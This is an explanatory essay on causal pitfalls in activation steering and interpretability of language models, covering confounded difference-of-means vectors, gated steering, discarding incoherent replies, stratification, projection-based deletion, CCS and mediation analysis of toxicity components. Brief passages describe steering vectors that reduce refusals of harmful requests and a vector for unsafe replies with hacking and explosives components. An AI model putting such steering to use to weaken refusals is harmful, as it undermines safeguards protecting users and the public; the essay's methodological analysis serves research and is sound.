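A researcher who picks a site this way and then edits it still gets an unbiased estimate of the edit's effect, but she may have edited the wrong place. When Ma and colleagues amplified each of the three top-ranked features in one model, its accuracy on competition mathematics problems went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and on science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They don't put much weight on this small test, because a feature that only makes a model write "wait" more often could also have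 raised the scores. An activation with a large effect on reasoning but no strong correlation with it would not have been selected.

Choosing the site by its measured effect avoids the backdoor path, but the largest of many noisy estimates will usually overstate the true effect. The remedy is to choose the site on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this, selecting the task, layer and strength on separate calibration data. It also notes that, because the settings were selected for a strong effect, the experiment can show how steering works when it succeeds but not how often it succeeds.

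### Naming the edit after a concept

Suppose the researcher has a vector, adds it to the activations, and finds that the model becomes more polite. The edit had an effect, and the estimate of that effect is sound. Calling it the effect of *politeness* is a further step, which depends on the examples from which she built the vector. Difference of means is an estimate of how a concept changes the activations, and it has its own backdoor path if the examples with the concept also differ in some other way:

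concept ← choice of examples → topic → activation

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as confounders that a difference of means can pick up, and warns that some imbalance can remain even after researchers balance the examples. *ICON decomposition* describes a case in which neckties and beards appeared almost only in photographs of men, and steering an image generator towards neckties also produced moustaches. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that steering language models towards positive sentiment also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. This effect might come from the examples, or from an association the models learned in training, which balancing the examples would not remove.

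Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how far the name can be from the effect. They gave a small Llama model pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second or contradicts it. "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" to practically everything and caught none of 4,957 contradictions. The obvious repair is a vector for correct reasoning, built from the mean activation on items the model got right minus the mean on items it got wrong. But the model was right on the entailment items and wrong on the contradictions, so the subtraction also compares one type of item with the other:

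success ← type of item → activation

Adding this vector in a late layer raised accuracy on the contradictions from zero to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then added it on 500 entailment items, where the model's accuracy had been 99.6%. A vector that improved reasoning should have done no harm there, but accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 items. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" had matching effects. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and steering only at the answer word corrected all the errors, while steering during the reasoning corrected none.

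Yuan and Vlachos say that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their table shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at several strengths below the one they used. If the table is right, the damage on entailment items is partly due to the strength they chose. The timing result would still suggest that the vector changes the answer without changing the reasoning.

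Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably shifts a behaviour a handle on that behaviour. Claiming that the model represents honesty, and that the vector is its variable for honesty, takes more evidence, such as showing that the vector works on other kinds of text and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Making the claim without that evidence is their second kind of failure, in which the evidence is on the right rung of the causal ladder but fits several answers. If the honest examples in a dataset are always formal, "honesty" and "formality" are equally good names for the vector.

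Correlation between concepts has to be fairly strong before it does this much damage, at least in a controlled setting. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied how strongly pairs of concepts correlated in the training data and measured how well several methods recovered each concept. Probes and one type of sparse autoencoder performed steadily up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. Another type, designed for data in which several concepts change at once, performed steadily at much higher correlations. A modest imbalance in topic may therefore be tolerable, but in the dataset of Yuan and Vlachos, success and type of item were almost perfectly correlated.

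### Estimating from recordings alone

Some studies never intervene and estimate a component's effect from ordinary runs. Here nothing has cut the arrows into the component, so the original problem is still there in full:

component ← earlier layers → output

Joshi and colleagues use this graph to explain why a layer's effect on refusal can't be identified from how well the layer predicts refusal. An earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the layer and refusal. For example, layer 8 might encode that a request is about weapons. A head in layer 12 reads this and becomes active, and a later layer also reads it and starts a refusal. The head would be active on nearly every refused prompt, even if no later layer used its output.

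Probing can lead to the same mistake. According to Joshi and colleagues, Elazar and others showed in 2021 that how accurately a probe can read a property from a model isn't correlated with how important that property is to the model's performance.

Overwriting the head would reveal its effect, apart from complications with the other paths around it, but people still work from recordings, mostly because interventions take more compute and labor. Recording every neuron takes one forward pass per prompt, whereas intervening on each neuron takes a separate pass for each, and Joshi and colleagues add that someone often has to judge the resulting text by hand. With recordings, adjusting for the earlier layers would close the backdoor path in principle, but those layers determine the component's value, so holding them fixed leaves almost nothing to compare.

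### Letting the prompt decide

The simplest steering rule adds αv to the activation on every prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this rule and lists other proposed rules, including conditional and dynamic steering, in which the edit may depend on the input. Joshi and colleagues count a change as an intervention if it is "set by the experimenter, not determined by the natural computation". A rule that depends on the prompt partly fits this definition, since the experimenter writes the rule but the prompt helps determine the edit.

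Suppose that a model solves 20% of hard prompts and 90% of easy ones. Steering raises its success on hard prompts to 40%. The developer doesn't want to disturb the easy prompts, so the system steers only the hard ones. Later, somebody looks at the logs and finds that steered prompts succeeded 40% of the time and unsteered prompts 90% of the time. Steering appears to cost 50 percentage points, when it has in fact doubled the success rate wherever the system used it. The graph is

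steering ← difficulty → success

which is the drug example again, with difficulty in the place of resistance. If half the prompts are hard, the rule raises overall success from 55% to 65%.

Adjusting for difficulty can't fix the comparison because the system steered every hard prompt and no easy one. Neither group contains both steered and unsteered prompts, so the overlap condition fails. The researcher can't use the adjustment formula, even though they know exactly what the confounder is and have measured it without error.

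A less accurate rule would leave both steered and unsteered prompts to compare at each difficulty level. Suppose that among 500 hard and 500 easy prompts, the system steers 400 of the hard ones and, by mistake, 50 of the easy ones, on which steering has no effect.

| Difficulty | Steered | Prompts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | yes | 400 | 160 |
| Hard | no | 100 | 20 |
| Easy | yes | 50 | 45 |
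| Easy | no | 450 | 405 |

Steered prompts succeed 20 points more often than unsteered ones when the prompts are hard and equally often when they are easy, so weighting the two levels equally gives a gain of 10 points. The raw success rates still make steering look seriously harmful, at 45.6% with it and 77.3% without. The adjusted estimate is right only if, within each level, the system's mistakes were unrelated to a prompt's chance of success. If the 100 hard prompts it missed were the least hard of the hard ones, they would have succeeded more often than the other 400 even without steering, and the estimate would be too low.

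A better solution in the laboratory is to run the hard prompts again without steering, which measures the 20-point effect directly. The effect on easy prompts remains unknown until someone steers those too. When a rerun is impossible, as with real users' conversations, the developer can plan ahead and randomly switch off steering for a small share of the prompts that qualify for it.

The size of the edit can also depend on the prompt. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) raises a sparse autoencoder feature by α times the length of the activation vector at that token, so that the edit has the same relative size everywhere. Because the researchers choose α, comparing two values of it on the same prompts is not confounded. Comparing prompts that received large edits with prompts that received small ones can be confounded, because the text that made the activation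 vector long may also affect the outcome.

Gating can also make steering look better than it is. Yuan and Vlachos first report 100% with no side effects, which they attribute entirely to the gate. The gate applied the vector only to families of items whose right answer was "contradiction", so it in effect used the answers. When they put the same gate on the constant added to the word's score, that also reached 100% without side effects. The study measured the effect of pushing towards "contradiction" when the answer is "contradiction", which is very little evidence of what the vector does to a model's reasoning.

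### Throwing away incoherent replies

Strong steering often turns some replies into nonsense, and it is tempting to remove these before scoring the rest. But coherence is an effect of the edit, and it depends on the prompt too, so this conditions on a collider:

edit → coherence ← difficulty → success

Without steering, the same 500 hard and 500 easy prompts have success rates of 20% and 90%, or 55% overall. This time steering improves no replies, ruins half of those to hard prompts, and leaves all the others unchanged. The researcher discards the 250 ruined replies and scores the remaining 750, of which 450 easy ones and 50 hard ones succeed. That is 66.7%, an apparent gain of nearly 12 points. If she keeps all 1,000 and counts the ruined ones as failures, the rate is 50%, a loss of 5 points. The apparent gain came from removing hard prompts from the steered group but not from the unsteered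 group.

Dropping the same 250 prompts from both groups restores a fair comparison. The unsteered model also succeeds on 500 of the other 750, so the effect on those prompts is zero. But those are the prompts on which steering did no damage, and the researcher can identify them only by steering. Keeping every reply and reporting coherence as a separate result is usually more useful.

Automatic scoring can have a similar effect without anyone deciding to discard anything, because a program that looks for answers in a fixed format gives no credit for correct answers in other formats. Yuan and Vlachos found that steering raised one DeepSeek model's score on their benchmark to between 94% and 100%. After reading the individual replies, they concluded that the vector had made the model answer in the required format but had not repaired its reasoning.

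## How does a confounder get into a steering vector, and how can it be removed?

A researcher who subtracts the average activation on polite cooking texts from the average on rude political texts gets a vector that points partly towards politics. We can calculate how far, if we assume that each property of a text adds its own fixed vector to the activation:

h = b + C·c + T·t + noise

Here b is a baseline that all texts share. C is 1 if the text is rude and 0 if it is polite, and T is 1 if the text is about politics and 0 if it is about cooking. Rudeness adds the vector c, politics adds the vector t, and the noise averages to zero.

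Every rude text contains c but only some rude texts contain t, so the mean activation of the rude texts is b + c + t × P(T = 1 | C = 1). The mean of the polite texts is b + t × P(T = 1 | C = 0). Subtracting gives

v = c + t × [P(T = 1 | C = 1) − P(T = 1 | C = 0)]

The difference of means is the concept direction plus the topic direction times the gap in topic frequency between the two groups.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the concept vector c is (2, 0) and the topic vector t is (0, 3). If 90% of the rude texts and 10% of the polite ones are political, the gap is 0.8 and the steering vector is (2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 3) = (2, 2.4). Its cosine is 0.64 with the concept direction and 0.77 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering with this vector therefore pushes the model harder towards politics than towards rudeness.

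If 90% of the texts in both groups were political, the gap would be zero and the vector would be (2, 0). A small gap has little effect on the vector's direction as long as politics doesn't move the activations far. With a gap of 0.2, the vector is (2, 0.6) and its cosine with the concept is 0.96. If politics moved the activations five times as far, the same gap would lower the cosine to 0.55.

The formula has an additional term for each other property whose frequency differs between the groups. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as common differences.

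Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't help, because the topic term isn't noise that averages out. Mislabelled texts are less of a problem. Swapping the labels of 30% of the texts in each group makes the vector 0.4 times as long but doesn't change its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports experiments in which random or mislabelled data did not systematically turn the difference of means away from the true vector, but bad examples that all shared another behaviour did. Steering sometimes got worse even when the angle was unaffected, so the lost length can still matter.

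### Comparing within topics

Here the rudeness of the text is the treatment and the activation is the outcome, and adjusting for topic blocks the backdoor path between them. The adjusted vector is

v_adj = Σz P(z) [mean of h with the concept at z − mean of h without it at z]

This is the adjustment formula with a difference of means inside each topic. Here is the example with 100 rude texts, 100 polite texts and a baseline of zero.

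| Topic | Text | Number | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | rude | 90 | (2, 3) |
| Politics | polite | 10 | (0, 3) |
| Cooking | rude | 10 | (2, 0) |
| Cooking | polite | 90 | (0, 0) |

The difference is (2, 0) for politics and (2, 0) for cooking, so the average is (2, 0), which is the concept direction.

Adjustment makes the estimate less precise. Half the weight in each group now falls on a cell of only ten texts, and if the noise is the same size in every text, the standard error is about 1.7 times that of the plain difference of means. A regression of the activation on both rudeness and topic would also give (2, 0) here.

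If a model writes shorter replies *because* it is being rude, length is an effect of the treatment and should be left out of the adjustment set.

### Matched pairs and balanced collections

It's often easier to remove the confounder while collecting the texts. If the researcher writes every text twice, once rudely and once politely, both groups contain exactly the same topics, and each pair is its own stratum. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, note that for equally weighted matched pairs the difference of means equals the average of the differences within pairs.

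*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes strict pairs of this kind. A language model proposed 100 subjects for each concept, and the researchers put each subject into a fixed sentence that used a word for one extreme of the concept or the other, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences differ only in that word, so the pairs also balance unlabeled properties, which stratification can't do. However, such pairs can't separate the concept of happiness from the word "happy".

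When the prompts in a contrast pair differ in more than the target concept, the steering vector picks up the other differences too. One of the formality pairs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts differ in medium and addressee as well as formality, so the vector will contain some of "email" and some of "colleague". The same problem occurs in image generation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction came from prompts in which the old people were mostly men, and it changed people's gender along with their age. The remedy was to have a language model write balanced pairs and to use only the tokens that express the concept.

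Some datasets already contain pairs. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for instance, has true and false answers to the same questions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) computes one vector per question and weights all questions equally, which is a stratified difference of means with the question as the stratum. For data without pairs, it uses the plain difference between group means.

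Even when the prompts with and without a concept are balanced in topic, "without the concept" can mean different things. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" and with "This film lasts two hours". All three are about a film, but the two comparisons give different vectors. The first measures the effect of replacing blame with praise, and the second measures the effect of replacing a neutral remark with praise. This is a question of consistency, one of the assumptions behind adjustment, and changing the adjustment set can't resolve it.

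### Deleting the topic direction

Instead of comparing within topics, a researcher can estimate the topic direction and subtract from the steering vector whatever lies along it. If u is the topic direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

v' = v − (v·u) u

In the example, u is (0, 1) and v is (2, 2.4), so deletion gives (2, 0). Stratification gives the same result, but only because the concept and topic directions happen to be at right angles.

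Suppose that politics instead adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.8, 2.4). The difference of means is then (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1.8, 2.4) = (3.44, 1.92). Its component along (0.6, 0.8) is 3.6, and subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.28, −0.96). That vector has length 1.6 instead of 2 and a cosine of 0.8 with the concept. Stratification still returns (2, 0) because the topic's contribution is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it cancels whatever its direction.

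Deletion would cause this loss even with perfectly balanced data, because (2, 0) has a component of 1.2 along the topic direction, which deletion removes. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that orthogonal deletion leaves 1 − ρ² of the concept's squared length, where ρ is the cosine between the concept direction and the deleted direction. Here ρ is 0.6, so 64% is left.

The same work gives an oblique (slanted) projection that removes the unwanted direction and preserves the wanted one exactly. Applied to (3.44, 1.92), it returns (2, 0). But it can magnify other parts of an activation by up to 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 here and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. A more basic problem for building a steering vector is that the researcher must already know the concept direction.

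The stratified vector (2, 0) is how rudeness moves the activations, including some movement along the topic direction. If a researcher wants to make a model ruder without moving its activations along the topic direction at all, deleting that component is useful, and (1.28, −0.96) is the better vector. The two vectors serve different purposes, so a vector's cosine with the topic direction, whether low or high, doesn't prove whether the vector is confounded.

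The researcher also has to estimate the topic direction. If they estimate it from the same texts, as the mean on politics minus the mean on cooking, rudeness contaminates the estimate. In the first example, where t is (0, 3), the estimate is (0, 3) + 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 3). Deleting that direction from (2, 2.4) leaves about (0.56, −0.30). The cosine with the concept improves from 0.64 to 0.88, but less than a third of the length remains, so any noise in the estimate has a larger relative effect.

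Labels for both properties make it possible to remove the confounder without deleting anything. Under the additive assumption, the two contaminated differences are v = c + 0.8t and w = t + 0.8c, so c = (v − 0.8w) / 0.36 = ((2, 2.4) − (1.28, 2.4)) / 0.36 = (2, 0). This is in effect the regression estimate again. The divisor 0.36 is 1 − 0.8², so as the gap (0.8 here) approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and small errors in v and w become huge errors in c.

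Researchers who build emotion vectors use deletion without topic labels. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion influenced activity along a raw difference of means. They therefore collected emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which activations on those transcripts vary most, and projected enough of these directions out of every emotion vector to account for 50% of the neutral variance. The original transcripts aren't public, so the replication used newly constructed ones. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applies the procedure with 12,810 neutral examples and warns that it may discard information relevant to sentiment. This would be the same kind of loss as in the earlier change from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96), but with many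 directions removed instead of one.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that in a speech model, the cosine between the difference-of-means vectors for "angry" and "happy" fell from 0.69 to −0.56 after removal of the direction that four emotion vectors had most in common. Removing this direction did not completely fix the steering. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because removing the leading common direction from a few vectors leaves remainders that cancel out when suitably weighted. If three remainders of equal length cancel out, their cosines with one another are −0.5, so a value near −0.56 does not show that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites.

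### Erasing a concept from the activations

Work on deletion originally aimed to change the activations themselves so that no linear classifier could recover a given concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, a 2022 method by Ravfogel and colleagues, as a game in which one side trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and the other chooses a linear transformation of limited rank to prevent that.

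*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the game with a formula. Linear erasure is perfect exactly when the edited activations have zero covariance with the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, this means the two groups have the same mean after the edit, so LEACE deletes the difference-of-means direction. Many projections delete that direction. Earlier methods assumed an orthogonal one, but *LEACE* shows that an oblique one usually changes the activations less.

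This guarantee limits what a classifier can detect, but it doesn't protect other concepts. Using LEACE to erase politics from the 200 texts above deletes the direction (1.6, 3), which also removes some of the rudeness. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the requirement that the activations keep their covariance with a second label, which represents the task. The method is called SPLICE there and SPLINCE in later work. It protects the task from unnecessary damage, but it doesn't remove confounding, because with rudeness as the task, the covariance it preserves points along the contaminated vector, (2, 2.4).

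### Missing labels, empty cells and interactions

Stratification needs a topic label for every text, and a coarse label such as "politics" can leave some anger in the vector, as in the neuron example, where it could leave confounding. Matched pairs don't need labels, but they remove confounding only to the extent that the person or model writing them holds everything else fixed.

Stratification also fails when a cell is empty, for example if every rude text is political and every polite one is about cooking. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures by item type, which is impossible for their small Llama model because it got no contradictions right.

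Deleting the topic direction still gives an answer when some cells are empty. The contaminated vector is then (2, 3). If the researcher learns the topic direction from other texts, such as neutral ones about politics and cooking, deleting it gives (2, 0) in the right-angled example. But this works only if politics adds the same vector to rude texts as to neutral ones, which the data can't confirm because they contain no polite political text. Writing some polite political texts is usually better.

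When the contributions of topic and rudeness aren't additive, no single vector is right for every text. Suppose rudeness moves the activations of political texts by (2, 1) and those of cooking texts by (2, −1). If both topics are equally common, the stratified vector is (2, 0), which is the correct average effect but doesn't match the effect on any individual text. If 90% of the texts are political, the vector is (2, 0.8).

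There is some evidence that this happens. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took tweets for and against a position on five subjects, with the two sides balanced within each subject. They found the 20 main directions of variation for four subjects and measured how much of the for-against difference on the fifth lay within them. Across five models, these directions held between 30% and 74% of its squared length. For positive and negative reviews, with one domain held out, the range was 43% to 96%, and the figure was higher for reviews than for tweets in every model. Models thus seem to represent being for or against something rather differently from one subject to the next. But the test picks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so a low figure could also mean that the for-against difference is small compared with other variation.

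### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Even without topic labels, a researcher may have texts for many other concepts. If activations vary along some direction for all of those concepts too, the direction is probably not specific to the target concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which uses this idea.

CCS starts from the mean activation μ_c of each concept c, and from the grand mean μ_G, the average of these means. The raw vector for the target concept t is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G. The scatter of a concept is the average outer product of its activations after subtracting the grand mean:

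S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

Along any direction, S_c measures how far the concept's texts lie from the grand mean, counting both their spread and the displacement of their average. CCS then forms

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

and finds the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and those of the other concepts lie close to it. The number r sets the penalty for variation in the other concepts. The steering vector is δ_t projected onto the k directions. All of this takes one matrix decomposition and no training.

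We can extend the rudeness example with nine other concepts whose texts are half political and half about cooking, ignoring those concepts' own directions. The rudeness texts are still 90% political. δ_t is then (1.8, 1.08), and its cosine with the concept direction is 0.86. With k = 1, the projected vector has a cosine of 0.91 at r = 1 and 0.997 at r = 10. The texts for the nine concepts vary widely along the topic direction, and a larger r penalises that variation more heavily.

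The penalty depends on the other concepts' texts varying in topic. If the nine other concepts had no political texts, politics would look like a property of rudeness. With r = 10, the projected vector would have a cosine of 0.56 with the concept, slightly worse than δ_t's 0.60 without projection.

To test the method against a known confounder, the researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped the texts into five topics by clustering their activations. They built two training sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The score, which ranges from 0 to 2, combines a language model's ratings of whether the reply contains the concept, whether it relates to the request, and how fluent it is.

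| Method | Training set | Score | Cosine with planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean only (δ_t) | natural mix | 0.565 | not given |
| Grand mean only (δ_t) | skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | skewed | 0.583 | 0 by construction |

Skewing the topics lowered the grand-mean vector's score by 46%. The vector's cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. CCS, which did not use topic labels, kept 88% of the score it had on the natural mix of topics. The "oracle" used the labels to find and remove the topic direction.

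CCS closed most of the gap to the oracle, but neither method is backdoor adjustment. CCS never compares texts with and without the concept inside one topic, and it doesn't weight anything by P(z). Subtracting the grand mean changes which texts the target is compared with but doesn't hold the topic fixed. The projection, which accounts for most of the topic removal, removes directions by how much activations vary along them. It will therefore remove part of the concept if the other concepts vary along the same direction, and it can leave in a topic that appears only in the target's texts. The oracle has the same weakness as deletion in the (1.28, −0.96) example. The researchers had the topic labels needed to compute the stratified difference of means, but they report no such comparison, so it is unknown how close CCS comes to proper adjustment.

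The main experiments used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks: AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, emotions, and TruthfulQA. CCS scored higher than six other activation steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its clearest lead was on AxBench, where it beat the strongest of these methods by 0.28 to 0.32 points (48% to 70%) and the ordinary difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points (75% to 151%). Prompting the model to include the concept worked better than CCS on AxBench (0.97 against 0.78 for the Llama model), but CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks.

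Twenty-three people rated 296 of the AxBench replies and ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model had. In 20-turn conversations with one model, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 36% to 10% with the difference of means, and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

Tuning explains some of CCS's lead, but it isn't the main explanation. The researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, whereas the difference of means has neither setting. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Projection also improved both raw vectors, adding 0.28 to 0.36 points to the difference of means and 0.17 to 0.19 to the grand-mean vector. Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and using 50 did worse than using 20.

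It's less clear that removing confounders produces these gains. In 7 of the 36 combinations of model and target for emotions and personality traits, tuning selected r = 0. This setting removes the penalty for variation in other concepts, so the method keeps only the directions along which the target's own activations lie furthest from the grand mean. In those cases, the improvement must come from something other than the contrast with other concepts, perhaps discarding noise. The planted-topic test provides the direct evidence about confounding, and it covers ten concepts and one kind of confounder.

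### Splitting a steering vector into parts

A researcher who suspects that a steering vector is a mixture, but doesn't know of what, can try to split it into components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) pair each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and take the difference, which gives thousands of small steering vectors instead of one. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with only 16 features, of which about four are active at a time. The autoencoder reconstructs each difference as a weighted sum of the 16 feature directions, with no constant term and no negative weights, so those directions are candidate components of the steering vector.

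They applied this to a vector for medical text, built by contrasting questions about biomedical research with general instructions. In one layer of a Qwen model, the vector split into components for cell signalling, medical treatment, the framing of a topic as a research finding, and disease. In a layer of a Llama model, one component was frequent use of the word "patients". A vector for unsafe replies contained components for hacking and explosives, but also one for calling the request illegal or unethical, so steering with the whole vector to make a model less safe would have added part of a refusal.

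To measure how pure the ingredients were, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with each vector on 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept in each output, and computed how similar the names were. The average similarity was between 0.14 and 0.21 for the medical vector, depending on model and layer, and between 0.33 and 0.46 for its ingredients. The unsafe vector's ingredients were also more consistent than the whole vector in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the whole vector was already narrow because it mostly represented cyberattacks. However, the researchers had kept only ingredients that passed a filter. By applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences, they found that it explained part of the improvement, but the autoencoder's ingredients were still more consistent in most settings.

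The pairing resembles matching, but it matches on the activation, which the concept affects. The most similar negative activation will often have the same topic, which is useful, but it will also tend to be the one where the concept makes the least difference. The pairs therefore probably understate the concept's effect on the activation. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim to estimate a causal effect, and this may matter little for finding ingredients.

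The autoencoder doesn't separate the concept from the confounders either, so the researcher has to decide whether a feature such as "research findings" belongs in a medical vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) automates this decision by using explanations of the features to identify the spurious ones. It then subtracts those from the difference of means and adds relevant features that the data missed. This method still removes confounders by deleting directions, and which directions it deletes depends on how good the explanations are.

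### Recovering concepts without labels

Without labels, an algorithm generally needs a further assumption to find the separate concept directions, because infinitely many sets of directions fit the same activations equally well. The usual assumption is that concepts sometimes vary separately.

Some methods recover concept directions only up to an unknown linear mixture. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that this isn't enough for steering, because each learned vector may change every concept at once. In the running example, (2, 2.4) is one part rudeness and 0.8 parts politics, and (1.6, 3) is one part politics and 0.8 parts rudeness. To undo the mixture, the researcher needs the number 0.8, which comes from counting labelled texts. Without labels, the researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in a single concept.

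In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for pairs of classes in the model's behaviour that differ in only one concept. In their example, a model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but for middling occupations its answer depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour. Men and women in middling occupations differ only in gender, and the high and low earners differ only in occupation. The key assumption is that every concept has at least one pair of classes where changing that concept alone can move an input from one class to the other.

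The algorithm receives the classes but not the concepts. It compresses the activations into a few numbers and trains them to predict the class. It also requires that, for each pair of classes, changing just one of the numbers turns some example in one class into some example in the other. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds and the concepts affect the behaviour in a simple (logit-linear) way, the numbers match the true concepts apart from their order and scale.

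They tested this with real biographies and artificial answers generated from gender and occupation. On a scale where 1 means each learned number captures only one concept, their method scored 0.86 on activations from a Llama model. Training on the prediction alone scored 0.05. An existing sparse autoencoder reached at most 0.76, even when they used the labels to pick its best feature for each concept. However, they designed the artificial answers to satisfy the assumption, so these scores show that the method works when the assumption is true.

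Goyal and colleagues tested their algorithm on only one real behaviour, refusal. They sorted prompts into three classes by how likely the Llama model was to refuse, and trained two numbers per prompt to explain the classes. They did not tell the algorithm which prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but alarmingly worded. When they plotted these three kinds of prompt, one number seemed to track harmfulness and the other topic, which would be the separation that a steering vector for refusal needs. There is no ground truth to check this interpretation against, and they leave steering with such directions to future work.

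## What changes when neurons are ranked with conversation topic adjusted for?

Topic can distort a ranking of a model's components, just as it made the neuron that fired mostly on politics prompts look responsible for toxic replies. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to adjust such a ranking for topic, in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They report that toxicity then becomes less localised, with more components contributing to it. This matters for attempts to reduce toxicity by finding a few components and switching them off.

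The aim was to find a small set of neurons, but the ranked components are whole layers. No later paper appears to have repeated the analysis.

### The graph and the estimand

Fotouhi and colleagues draw a graph with four variables:

topic → prompt → activation → reply

Two more arrows go directly to the reply, one from the topic and one from the prompt. The arrow from the prompt represents every route through the model that bypasses the chosen component. The prompt is the treatment, the component's activation is the mediator, and the outcome is whether the reply is toxic. The arrow from topic to reply is the paper's addition to earlier work, and it opens the backdoor path prompt ← topic → reply.

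The goal is to measure how much of the prompt's effect passes through the component. Let μ(q, q′) be the probability of a toxic reply to prompt q if the component had the activation it has on another prompt, q′, while the rest of the model still responded to q. The natural indirect effect of changing q to q′ is μ(q, q′) − μ(q, q). The estimand is the average indirect effect, which is the mean of this difference over all pairs of prompts in the dataset.

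A researcher could measure μ(q, q′) by patching the activation from q′ into a run on q. Fotouhi and colleagues instead estimate it from ordinary runs. This takes one forward pass per prompt and avoids the unnatural inputs that some patching studies create by corrupting the prompt.

In an invented example of this weighting, a component is "high" on 80% of insulting prompts and 20% of mild ones. Replies to insulting prompts are toxic 30% of the time when the component is high and 10% of the time when it is low. Of 100 insulting prompts, 26 get toxic replies, 24 with the component high and 2 with it low. To estimate how many would be toxic if the component behaved as it does on mild prompts, we weight each run by the probability of its activation on a mild prompt divided by the probability on an insulting one. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for high runs and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for low runs. The weighted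 number of toxic replies is 24 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 14, so μ is 14% and the indirect effect is 14% − 26% = −12 percentage points.

The general formula comes from economics. Huber, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect effects of continuous treatments*, weighted cases by two propensity scores, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Mediation Effects with A General Treatment*, extended the approach to treatments of any kind. After some rearrangement with Bayes' rule, a toxic reply to prompt i, compared with prompt j, contributes

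w(qᵢ, zᵢ) × [ f(nᵢ | qⱼ, zᵢ) / f(nᵢ | qᵢ, zᵢ) − 1 ]

where n is the activation, z is the topic and f is a probability density. The fraction is the same kind of weight as the 0.25 and the 4, now within a topic. The factor w(q, z) = f(q) / f(q | z) adjusts for topic by reducing the weight of prompts that are more common within their topic than overall. Replies that aren't toxic contribute zero.

Fotouhi and colleagues give this calculation in two different ways. Their equation subtracts 1 from the whole product of weights, which leads to the expression above, but their algorithm box subtracts it only from the topic part. The box's version would give every component a score of exactly zero when topic is left out, yet they plot a baseline without topic, so the equation is the version to follow.

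### Entropy balancing

Estimating the densities separately brings back the problem of propensity scores near zero. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawato, 2025) gives an example in which two probabilities of 0.01 in the denominator produce a weight of 9,900. Fotouhi and colleagues report that fitting Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the prompt vectors leads to such extreme scores and unstable results.

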